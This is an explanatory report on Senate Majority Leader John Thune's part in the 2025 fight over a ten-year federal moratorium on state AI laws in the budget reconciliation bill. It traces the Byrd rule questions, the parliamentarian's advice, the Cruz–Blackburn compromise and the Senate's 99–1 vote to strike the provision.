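# John Thune and the moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill

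## What was the moratorium, and what power did Thune have over it?

In 2025 congressional Republicans included a provision in the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

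The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Its supporters wanted to spare AI companies from having to follow different rules in different states. Neither the House nor the Senate version set federal AI rules to replace the state rules it would have suspended.

John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, was the Senate majority leader throughout. He won his seat in 2004 by defeating Tom Daschle, then the Senate's Democratic leader (Tupper, 2024, *Thune's political journey comes full circle, 20 years after toppling a leader*). He later chaired the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, which handles technology policy, and co-wrote an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. His official biography from the Senate Republican Leader's office lists him as still a member of that committee in the Congress that began in 2025. It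 also lists a series of party posts, ending with whip, the leader's deputy, from 2019 through 2024. Republican senators elected him leader in November 2024, by 29 votes to 24 over John Cornyn of Texas in the final round, according to Ballotpedia's *John Thune*, and he took over in January 2025.

### The House text: a direct ban

The moratorium began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2025. Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred state and local governments, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws.

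The ban extended well beyond chatbots because it covered any "automated decision system", which the bill defined as a computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* gave hiring, housing and government benefits as examples of areas the ban would affect, and noted that it covered existing laws as well as new ones.

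The moratorium had narrow exemptions. It did not apply to a provision of state law to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. Any other law had to meet three conditions, joined by "and" in the text. Its main purpose and effect had to be to make AI easier to deploy or adopt. It could not impose a substantive requirement on AI unless the requirement came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. And any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. Read literally, these conditions would not exempt an ordinary consumer-protection statute, because its purpose is not to make AI easier to deploy, although the language about generally applicable law seems meant to protect such statutes.

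According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the exemption for criminal penalties and a phrase limiting the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" were late additions. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

The same section also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. The money had almost nothing to do with the ban. The department could have bought its software whether or not California regulated chatbots, and it would have spent the same amount if a state had defied the ban. This did not matter in the House but was a serious defect in the Senate, as Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) had warned when the text first appeared.

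### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, the practice of holding up a bill by prolonging debate. Republicans had 53 seats, so they used reconciliation, a budget procedure that limits debate by law. *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the steps. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, which instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees then write legislation to meet those targets. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited to 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it.

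The Senate adopted the budget resolution for the 2025 bill on 5 April by 51–48, and the House followed on 10 April by 216–214, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. A budget resolution sets an amount of money for a committee to find or spend, but it cannot specify which policies the committee uses to do so. That freedom made it possible to include a ban on state AI laws in a bill about taxes and spending.

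The Senate's Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, keeps "extraneous" matter out of reconciliation bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six definitions of extraneous matter, two of which were directly relevant to the moratorium.

One Byrd rule test treats a provision as extraneous if it does not change federal spending or revenue. A provision can avoid this if it is a "term and condition" of spending, such as a rule about who is eligible for a grant. The Congressional Research Service describes a rough check in which a condition is arguably extraneous if deleting it would not change estimated spending. The House moratorium did poorly on this check because deleting it would not have changed the Commerce Department's $500 million.

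The other definition covers provisions whose budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to their policy effects. Applying it takes judgment, and a provision can meet this definition even if its budgetary effects are large. In 2015 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the individual mandate, the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most people hold health insurance. Repealing it along with a similar mandate on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, still advised that repealing the individual mandate was extraneous because its purpose was to change national policy. Republicans then kept the mandate but cut the tax penalty for violating it to zero. Some argued that this had the same effect as repeal, but the parliamentarian advised that it was allowed.

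So a policy that would violate the Byrd rule as a direct mandate can sometimes comply if it is written as a change to federal funding. The Senate wrote its version of the moratorium this way.

### The Senate text: a condition on broadband money

On 5 June 2025 Ted Cruz of Texas, Thune's fellow Republican and the chairman of the Commerce Committee, published the committee's part of the bill. It attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a fund that helps states extend internet access. TCAI, an advocacy group that follows AI legislation, reproduces the full text in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025).

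Cruz's draft added $500 million to BEAD and allowed the programme to pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband. After enactment, the government could not commit BEAD money to a state that was enforcing AI laws in breach of the moratorium. States had to certify that they were complying, and the federal agency in charge could "deobligate", or take back, money it had already promised to a state that was not complying.

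Cruz's draft kept the ten-year ban almost word for word but changed two of the exemptions. It dropped the one for criminal penalties and loosened the one for generally applicable law, which now expressly included common law, the rules that courts develop through their decisions.

Cruz most likely changed the mechanism because of the Byrd rule. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, judged that a standalone ban was unlikely to survive the rule, and a ban attached to grant money at least resembles an eligibility rule. Later events fit this explanation. In June the parliamentarian approved a further revision, which called the measure a "temporary pause" instead of a moratorium, and Axios (2025) described the changes as crucial to satisfying the rule. Cruz also had a possible political motive. The House ban had run into Republican concern about states'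 rights, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025), and a condition on a grant is easier to present as a choice.

The main dispute over the text was how free states were to refuse the condition. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out that the new $500 million was small next to BEAD's existing $42.45 billion, which the government had already committed to the states. If the condition reached only the new money, a state could keep its AI laws and lose only its modest share of that money. If it reached the whole fund, a rural state that refused might lose most of its broadband programme. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it reached the whole fund. She said the agency could take back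 the old money and hand it out again with the new conditions attached, so 1.2% of the fund would be enough to bind every state that took any of it. Cruz claimed the condition had a narrower reach.

The Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* rejected the idea that the moratorium was optional. The June draft gives this argument some support. Its ban has a separate subsection, which forbids any "eligible entity" to enforce AI laws and does not mention money. An eligible entity is a state or territory, so the ban as written also covers those that refuse the funds. However, the draft specified only financial penalties, and press accounts generally treated the measure as a funding condition. Communications Daily was still calling it a "voluntary freeze" on the day the Senate struck it.

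### How a provision survives, or doesn't, on the floor

Before a reconciliation bill reaches the Senate floor, it goes through an informal review that Senate staff call the "Byrd bath". Staff take doubtful provisions to the parliamentarian (Elizabeth MacDonough in 2025), who advises whether each one breaks the Byrd rule. Committees can then redraft the provisions, as Cruz did.

The rule applies only if a senator raises a point of order on the floor. The presiding officer then rules on the objection with the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, the offending words are removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Keeping the words in takes 60 votes, either to waive the rule or to overturn the ruling. If MacDonough had advised against the moratorium and the presiding officer had followed her advice, a single Democrat could have had it struck, and the 53 Republicans could not have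 saved it alone.

Her approval removed only that danger. When the 20 hours of debate run out, the Senate begins a "vote-a-rama." The law limits debate on a reconciliation bill but not the time spent voting, so senators can keep offering amendments with almost no discussion. By custom, the two sides share about two minutes to explain each amendment, and the voting continues until nobody has another to offer. The session on the 2025 bill lasted more than a day and included a record 45 consecutive roll calls, according to Mahoning Matters.

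Amendments must be relevant to the bill, and an amendment that deletes part of the bill meets that requirement. A simple majority can adopt it. Senators can therefore still remove a provision during the vote-a-rama after it has passed the Byrd bath, as they did with the moratorium.

### What the majority leader controls

The majority leader's clearest power is over timing. The U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders* explains that the leader schedules the Senate's business and has the right to speak first when several senators want the floor. Very little of this power comes from written rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019) traces it to precedent and custom. In Legislative Procedure's *What Makes Senate Leaders So Powerful?*, the political scientist James Wallner notes that any senator may move to take up a bill, but the others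 choose to leave this to the leader. The leader has more power than usual over a reconciliation bill because opponents cannot filibuster the motion to bring it to the floor.

Speaking first also lets the leader offer a substitute, a complete replacement text, before anyone else can offer anything. In 2025 the Senate worked from a substitute, amendment 2360, rather than from the House's wording. If the leader left the moratorium out of the substitute, its supporters would need a majority to add it, while if he kept it, its opponents would need a majority to remove it. A leader who wanted the moratorium gone could have dropped it at this stage without a recorded vote, though this would have caused a quarrel with Cruz.

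Thune could also bargain with senators. The Congressional Institute's *Senate Majority Leader* counts building agreement among Republican senators as part of the job. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so Thune could lose at most three Republicans on the final vote. Every doubtful senator therefore had leverage over the whole bill, and a leader in that position has reason to trade away a side provision that threatens a vote.

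The leader also has the largest say in whether to fight the parliamentarian. MacDonough's advice is not binding. If the presiding officer ignored it and ruled a provision in order, opponents would need 60 votes to overturn the ruling. Leaders seldom want this, because the other party can do the same when it next holds the majority. Thune did take Byrd rule questions to the floor in 2025, but they were about how to count the bill's cost, not about AI. The Congressional Research Service records that, during consideration of the substitute, he raised points of order about long-term deficits and whether committees had met their budget targets. Washington Examiner's *Big, beautiful vote-a-rama amendments* lists a vote on the deficit question as the first of the session.

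Cruz, not Thune, controlled the drafting, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. He wrote the moratorium's Senate text and released the revised version, which the committee announced in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. In a letter of 11 June, members who disliked the committee's handling of the text asked Cruz to hold a markup, a meeting at which a committee debates and amends a bill, instead of "fast tracking" the text to the floor (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). A leader can press a chairman for changes, and Thune perhaps had more influence than most leaders because he had chaired the same committee.

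Thune also could not prevent a vote on an amendment he opposed. Wallner describes how a leader can block other senators' amendments to an ordinary bill by using the right to speak first to fill every available amendment slot. A reconciliation bill has no limit on the number of amendments, so any senator could force a vote on deleting the moratorium during the vote-a-rama, and Thune could not control how the other senators voted.

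## What did Thune say and do before the floor votes?

Thune was late to address the moratorium and said little about it in public. On 13 May 2025, the day the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the ban, he had not yet reviewed the AI language, he told Privacy Daily (*Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*, 2025). South Dakota's other senator, the Republican Mike Rounds, called a "hodgepodge" of state rules a "bad outcome" and already backed the House's concept, though he was open to changing the wording.

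After the House passed the bill, reporters asked Thune whether the ban could survive the Byrd rule. "We'll see," he answered (Caldwell, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill*). Cruz called the ban "terrific policy" but admitted that it might not survive a challenge, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*.

Whether Thune endorsed the House ban in those weeks is less certain. AllMind AI's *Thune on AI moratorium*, an automated news summary for investors, says he supported it for the sake of consistent policy and competitiveness. But the summary doesn't quote him supporting it or name the report it is based on, and Caldwell's article includes only his "We'll see" remark. The first good evidence of Thune's own view is from late June.

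### The interview of 25 June

Thune gave his longest explanation of his position in Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*. He wanted the United States to lead in AI and quantum technology and thought government should regulate them with "a light touch" rather than "a heavy hand". He expected "some version" of the freeze on state laws to stay in the bill, but said it might change because of what senators were telling him.

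Axios asked Thune how Congress could know which policies would work ten years ahead when the technology was moving so fast. "I don't think you can," Thune said. He said Congress could set some basic parameters but would have to come back and adjust them. When asked whether the freeze would tie the states' hands for a decade, he said everybody was trying to answer that question. He hoped Congress would legislate on AI "at some point" and thought both parties had enough at stake to do it.

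These remarks support a short pause better than the ten-year one the Senate was considering. The moratorium set no federal parameters that Congress could later adjust. Congress could have ended it early only by passing another law, which would ordinarily have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Rounds told Axios for the same article how hard it had become to get anything through Congress in a reasonable time.

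Despite Thune's admission, a supporter of the moratorium could argue that if nobody knows which rules will work, fifty legislatures should be stopped from writing them too early. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, praising the moratorium for putting "getting regulation right over getting it fast". Tech Policy Press' *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate* quotes Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, who drew the opposite conclusion: "Let the states experiment." Thune did not address either argument in the interview.

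Axios described Thune as a supporter of the moratorium, and its supporters generally used the same light-touch argument. But in the remarks Axios quoted, he did not endorse a ten-year ban. "Some version of it" is a forecast, which a leader counting votes could make whether he liked the provision or only tolerated it. Most likely, Thune wanted light federal rules in the end, would accept a freeze on state laws in the meantime, and was not strongly attached to the ten years. This is a fairly safe inference, but he did not say it in those remarks.

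### The parliamentarian's rulings and Cruz's rewrites

Thune had said he would not overrule MacDonough, the parliamentarian, before the AI provision reached her. When reporters asked about it on 2 June, he replied, "We're not going there" (Carney, 2025, *Thune vows not to overrule parliamentarian on megabill*). He had been saying so for months (Pecorin and Murray, 2025, *Senate GOP 'frustrated' by parliamentarian's Medicaid ruling in Trump's bill*). In an interview with Punchbowl News, which the Dreier Roundtable reproduced, Thune said that voting to restore provisions she had rejected would amount to abolishing the filibuster for ordinary legislation.

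Thune was not always so strict about Senate procedure. In May he had forced through procedural changes in the fight over California's vehicle-emissions waivers, according to PYMNTS's *Moratorium On State AI Regulations Clears Key Procedural Hurdle in Senate* (2025). But he kept his word on the budget bill, so if MacDonough had ruled against the moratorium, he would almost certainly have dropped it.

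Senate parliamentarian Elizabeth MacDonough advised on 21 June that the moratorium could stay in the budget bill under the Byrd rule. Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee announced the result, according to MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025). Cruz had written the text to win her approval.

Cruz's revised version called the freeze a "temporary pause", but its funding changes probably did more to satisfy a budget rule. Axios reported that Cruz had set aside $25 million for master services agreements, a kind of standing purchase contract, for AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks said this had helped. Parts of the section also now had an official cost estimate showing a small budgetary effect. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought another change was more important because he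 read it as letting the administration rescind existing broadband grants and restart them only if a state agreed to the pause. None of the reporting links Thune to this drafting.

The clearance lasted only a few days. On the evening of 25 June, Cruz and Cantwell met MacDonough. The next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough had concerns about the provision and wanted Cruz to rewrite it, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. The two parties still disagreed about whether the condition covered only the new $500 million or the whole broadband fund.

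Cantwell, the source for the request, was a little vague about it. When pressed on whether MacDonough had really asked for a rewrite, she said yes but added, "I don't know what they said". Cruz's spokeswoman refused to discuss private consultations and accused the Democrats of wishful thinking. Later events fit Cantwell's account better. News From The States reported that on Friday 27 June the parliamentarian allowed a narrower version to stay, and Cruz declared the issue "settled". Under that version, states would have to pause their AI laws only if they wanted a share of the new $500 million.

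Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI disagreed. In a 26 June memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), they argued that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. They also found a second problem that had received much less attention. The subsection containing the ban did not limit enforcement to the government, and courts have read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private companies sue. An AI company might therefore have sued to block a state law, or cited the moratorium in its defence when a state sued it.

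Under the Byrd rule's "term and condition" test, a state can promise not to enforce its AI laws in return for a grant, but a right for outside companies to sue that state is hard to describe as part of the bargain. Arnold and Bullock proposed a simple fix, making the loss of new broadband money the only penalty. When they published the memo, they noted that both problems remained relevant to the bill as of the afternoon of 30 June. If they were right, Cruz's last rewrite had not done what he said it did.

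Thune's promise about the parliamentarian was tested hardest on 26 June, after MacDonough had rejected a limit on the taxes that states use to draw more federal Medicaid money. The limit would have saved hundreds of billions of dollars. House Republicans wanted the Senate to sideline her and some wanted her fired, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune rejects GOP calls to sideline Senate parliamentarian* (2025). Asked whether he would overrule her, Thune said no, and that doing so "would not be a good outcome for getting a bill done", as The Hill's *Thune says he won't overrule Senate referee on Medicaid cuts* reported. After refusing to overrule her for that much money, he was very unlikely to do so for an AI provision.

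### Letters to the majority leader

Business groups urged Thune to keep the moratorium. On 9 June a coalition of trade associations wrote to him and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, that states and localities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. The coalition argued that one state's rules affect other states, because a company selling a single national product will build it to comply with whichever states regulate (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). On 26 June NVCA (2025), the venture capital association, told Thune of its "strong support" for the full ten-year moratorium, saying AI needs a stable and innovation-friendly policy environment. Cruz's committee collected similar statements from manufacturers, retailers and the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation.

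The White House also leaned toward supporting the moratorium. House Speaker Mike Johnson told Caldwell that President Trump supported the provision "in its current form", and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended it in public. But Vice President JD Vance said he could "go both ways" and did not expect it to make the final bill, according to Axios' *Where the dividing lines fall on the state AI pause* (2025).

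Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders in May to oppose the moratorium. In early June, 260 state lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans, also wrote in opposition, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. On 26 June, groups representing states, cities and counties sent Thune and the other leaders a letter of "strong opposition". NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, posted the letter.

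On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, sent Thune and Johnson a letter that was probably the hardest for Thune to dismiss (Republican governors, 2025). They praised the bill's tax cuts, welfare changes and border measures, but asked the two leaders to remove "one small portion", the moratorium. They pointed out that Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people and that Utah required companies to disclose when a customer was dealing with AI. The moratorium, they argued, would stop such protections for ten years while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten" federal rules. They also objected that Congress was making the change in a budget bill without a proper public debate.

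Three Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky, also wrote to Thune on 25 June asking the leadership to drop the moratorium. PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025) reported the letter and cited a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, in which Americans opposed the moratorium by three to one and Trump voters by two to one. The institute had taken a side in the debate, so the exact ratios deserve some caution.

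### South Dakota

Some of the opposition came from Thune's home state, South Dakota. Governor Larry Rhoden signed the Republican governors' letter, and Attorney General Marty Jackley, also a Republican, was one of the forty attorneys general. In *Attorney General Jackley, AGs Oppose Budget Amendment* (South Dakota Attorney General, 2025), Jackley complained that Congress would strip away state protections "without replacing them with a viable federal regulatory framework". *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years* (Gross, Hult and Figueroa, 2025), published by the local news site South Dakota Searchlight on 16 May, gave his objections their own section.

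Liz Larson of Sioux Falls, the Democratic minority leader in the South Dakota Senate, helped lead the state lawmakers' campaign and was the lead Democratic signatory of the letter from the 260 (Sneve, 2025, *Sioux Falls lawmaker lead defender in struggle to preserve states' AI autonomy*, Dakota Scout). She told The Washington Post, in remarks repeated by Common Dreams, that she could "potentially" understand a moratorium if Congress were offering a better alternative. Thune also hoped for federal legislation, so they disagreed partly about whether that or a moratorium should come first.

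South Dakota had not regulated AI broadly, but it had two laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Senate Bill 79 of 2024 added computer-generated material to the state's child pornography laws, according to MultiState's *South Dakota*. Senate Bill 164 of 2025, which Larson sponsored, covers anyone who spreads an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate within 90 days of an election, intending to injure that candidate. Offenders face civil and criminal liability, but broadcasters, newspapers and websites are exempt, South Dakota Searchlight (2025) reported. The bill passed the state Senate 32–3 and the state House 45–24.

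The moratorium threatened Senate Bill 164 more than Senate Bill 79. The House ban's exemption for criminal penalties would have spared most of Senate Bill 79 and the criminal half of Senate Bill 164, but Cruz's June draft had no such exemption. His committee insisted that the Senate version would leave alone "tech-neutral" laws, including those on child sexual abuse material. Senate Bill 79 arguably fits that label because it extends an older law. The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 164* (2025), however, defines artificial intelligence in its opening section, and the committee did not list election deepfakes among the protected subjects. The law took effect on 1 July, according to Stateside's *2025 State Legislative Session Takeaways*. The Senate struck the moratorium the same day.

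Jackley had also personally asked Thune and Rounds for their support. After the vote he thanked both "for opposing this provision", in the South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Praises U.S. Senate For Striking State Prohibition* (2025). Both did vote against it in the end, but Rounds had backed the idea since May, and Thune had predicted less than a week before the vote that some version of it would stay in the bill.

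### The text that reached the floor

Thune controlled the timetable. He told Axios on 24 June that he expected voting on the bill to start that Friday, but the Senate didn't vote to begin debate until Saturday 28 June. The substitute text Thune brought to the floor still contained the AI provision.

Thune also chose to keep the provision in the substitute. Cruz had written it and MacDonough had allowed it, but Thune could have left it out. Three Republican senators and seventeen Republican governors had asked him in writing to remove it. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he left it in. Removing it would have meant a fight with Cruz, who had told Axios that the provision was "going to remain in the bill", and probably with the White House. Leaving it in was easier, since Hawley and several Democrats were already promising amendments to delete it, and the Senate could settle the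 matter with a vote.

Thune must have known that such a vote would be close. A senator could dislike the AI provision and still vote for the bill, so opposition to the moratorium did not by itself endanger the rest of the bill in the Senate. It could in the House, which had first passed the bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said she would vote against the bill if it came back with the moratorium.

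By 26 June, Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson had all come out against the moratorium, and four Republican votes were enough to delete the provision if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to do so. Paul disliked the federal government "telling the states what to do on any issue", according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). John Curtis of Utah was undecided, and Jim Banks of Indiana said he was "torn". To save the provision, its supporters had to win back at least one of the four and lose nobody else. Blackburn looked the most open to a deal. She had told Axios that she was "willing to work with Chairman Cruz" if states could keep protecting their citizens until a national standard was in place, and they began negotiating over the weekend.

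## Why did the Senate remove the provision 99–1, and what was Thune's part?

The Senate removed the moratorium largely because Blackburn abandoned a compromise with Cruz. On Sunday 29 June 2025 the two had agreed on a shorter version, which seemed to give him the votes to keep it, but she withdrew on Monday evening. Its supporters could then no longer count on a majority, and nearly all of them voted to delete it. Thune scheduled the vote and voted with the majority, but his main problem that night was finding the last votes to pass the whole bill.

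### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. In return, Blackburn dropped her planned amendment to delete the provision. She wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

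Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance another bill, her Kids Online Safety Act. That bill would require tech companies to protect children from harmful material. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) notes that Thune had recently reintroduced it with her. As majority leader, he could also have offered the bill time on the Senate floor in bargaining, but there is no report that he did.

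The Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 119th Congress, First Session* (2025) includes the full text of the compromise, amendment 2602. For five years, a state that took any of the new $500 million in broadband money could not enforce its laws regulating AI. It could still enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. It could also enforce a "generally applicable" law if that law addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The text's examples of such laws included those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's voice or likeness.

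Critics thought this last condition would cancel the exemptions. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, argued that many laws against AI-driven harms, including the ELVIS Act, necessarily burden AI disproportionately. More than 130 organisations made the same argument on 30 June in a letter to Thune, Schumer and the other senators. They expected tech companies to use the vague standard to challenge nearly any state law in court. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, thought the lawsuits might produce a new patchwork of state rules.

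The critics had a good case. The compromise did not define "undue" or "disproportionate", and it listed the protected subjects only as examples of generally applicable law. A statute written specifically about AI may not count as generally applicable, and South Dakota's law on election deepfakes would have raised the same question. A court might well have upheld such laws, on the grounds that Congress would hardly name child safety and voice rights in an exemption that protected neither. But states would have had to wait for a ruling, perhaps for much of the moratorium's five years.

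The compromise did not settle the argument over broadband money either. If a state accepted some of the new money and then broke the terms, the federal government could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text did not limit this to the new money. A state might therefore have put its share of the original $42.45 billion at risk by accepting a small additional grant. The 130 organisations also pointed out that states with many AI laws and healthy budgets would probably refuse the money. In that case, the compromise would have left in place much of the patchwork its supporters wanted to remove.

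Axios (2025) judged that Cruz's decision to tie the moratorium to broadband money "backfired", because groups could warn states that they might lose internet funding.

### Blackburn abandons the deal

On Sunday night the Institute for Law & AI, whose lawyers had criticised the earlier drafts, published an analysis of the new text and concluded that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leadership on Monday, according to Transformer, so Thune's office had probably heard of the problem before the deal collapsed.

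In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, written for The Verge, Nguyen reconstructs Monday's events. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, who runs a conservative legal group called the Article III Project, called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Davis asked for the first hour of Bannon's programme, *War Room*, to campaign against the compromise. Bannon then called Blackburn and told her that his audience would support her if she withdrew. By 2 p.m. lobbyists for the moratorium were hearing that she would offer an amendment to remove it. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that she had withdrawn from the compromise, though a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it.

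Blackburn confirmed it at 8 p.m. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens before it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law. At 9 p.m. she and Cantwell filed an amendment to delete the whole AI section. The Senate Commerce Committee announced that Cantwell had already filed one with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat.

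It is unclear who changed Blackburn's mind. Bannon and Davis claimed much of the credit, and Davis said 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Republican staffers and tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the outcome. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Her stated reason matches the legal criticism of the text, and on the Senate floor she also mentioned the concerns of governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members. Most likely the legal analysis gave her a reason to abandon an agreement that Trump reportedly favoured, and the conservative campaign made it safer for her to do so.

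### Why four Republicans were enough

If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to delete the provision, they would need four Republicans to pass the amendment without the vice president's vote. With only three, the vote would be tied 50–50 and the amendment would fail. The Senate rejected three other amendments 50–50 during the same session, each with the support of the whole Democratic caucus and three Republicans, according to the Congressional Record. Those amendments would have removed a school scholarship programme, spent airport rents on aviation safety, and taken $100 million from the White House budget office.

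Nguyen's account of Monday gives the following count.

| Republicans voting to delete | Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Paul | 49–51 | Moratorium stays |
| Hawley, Paul and Blackburn | 50–50 | Moratorium stays, unless the vice president votes to delete it |
| Hawley, Paul, Blackburn and Collins | 51–49 | Senate deletes the moratorium |

Hawley and Paul had opposed the moratorium for weeks. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate, signed on to the amendment late on Monday. By this count, Blackburn's return made the vote a tie and Collins's support broke it.

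The count may be too low because it leaves out Ron Johnson, whom The Texas Tribune (2025) had listed among the most ardent Republican opponents on 27 June. If he was still opposed, Blackburn's return gave opponents a fourth vote even without Collins. Gross also expected Jerry Moran of Kansas to vote against the moratorium, in which case opponents might not have needed Blackburn. But these positions mostly predated the compromise, and The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* noted that it was unclear whether the new terms satisfied Johnson and Hawley. Even after Blackburn withdrew, a congressional reporter quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* counted only three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, and Cruz told the reporter that "the night is young".

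Blackburn probably influenced other Republicans' votes. While she supported the compromise, a Republican who worried about children or musicians could vote for it and point to her approval. After she withdrew her support, a senator who still voted for it would have had to explain why her objections were wrong. She also sponsored an amendment herself, so Republicans who opposed the provision no longer had to vote for a Democratic one.

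### The vote on amendment 2814

Trump might still have saved the moratorium. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" in a private conversation on Sunday night, but Trump had not endorsed it in public. Lobbyists hoped for a statement at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. Davis had been urging the White House to stay silent, and by 3 a.m. it was clear that no statement would come, according to Nguyen.

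The Senate reached the AI section after 4 a.m. Thune asked for unanimous consent to take up six amendments in a set order, and nobody objected. The first was the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, which Blackburn had disowned about eight hours earlier, and the second was her amendment 2814 to delete the section. Because the list included both, adopting the compromise would not by itself have prevented a vote on deletion.

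Cruz called up the compromise and then withdrew it. He told the Senate that "in this body, your word is your currency" and that the deal would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. He blamed China, Democratic politicians such as Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. As Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, he did not mention the many Republican governors and state officials who had opposed the moratorium. Blackburn thanked Cruz for his work and argued that states had protected children and performers while Congress had shown that it "cannot legislate on emerging technology".

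Cruz then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. He said he recognised that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". The Senate was already using voice votes that night for amendments that both sides accepted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The Senate adopted her amendment, number 2814, by 99–1 on roll call 363. Thune, Rounds and Cruz all voted yes. The Congressional Record lists the vote under Monday 30 June because the Senate had been in continuous session since that day.

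The 99–1 vote made Republican opposition to the moratorium look much greater than it was, and the real division was probably closer to even. Cruz voted to delete a provision he had defended minutes earlier. Others who would have kept it had little reason to cast a recorded vote against governors and child-safety groups once they expected to lose. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said it had looked as if it might survive just hours before the vote.

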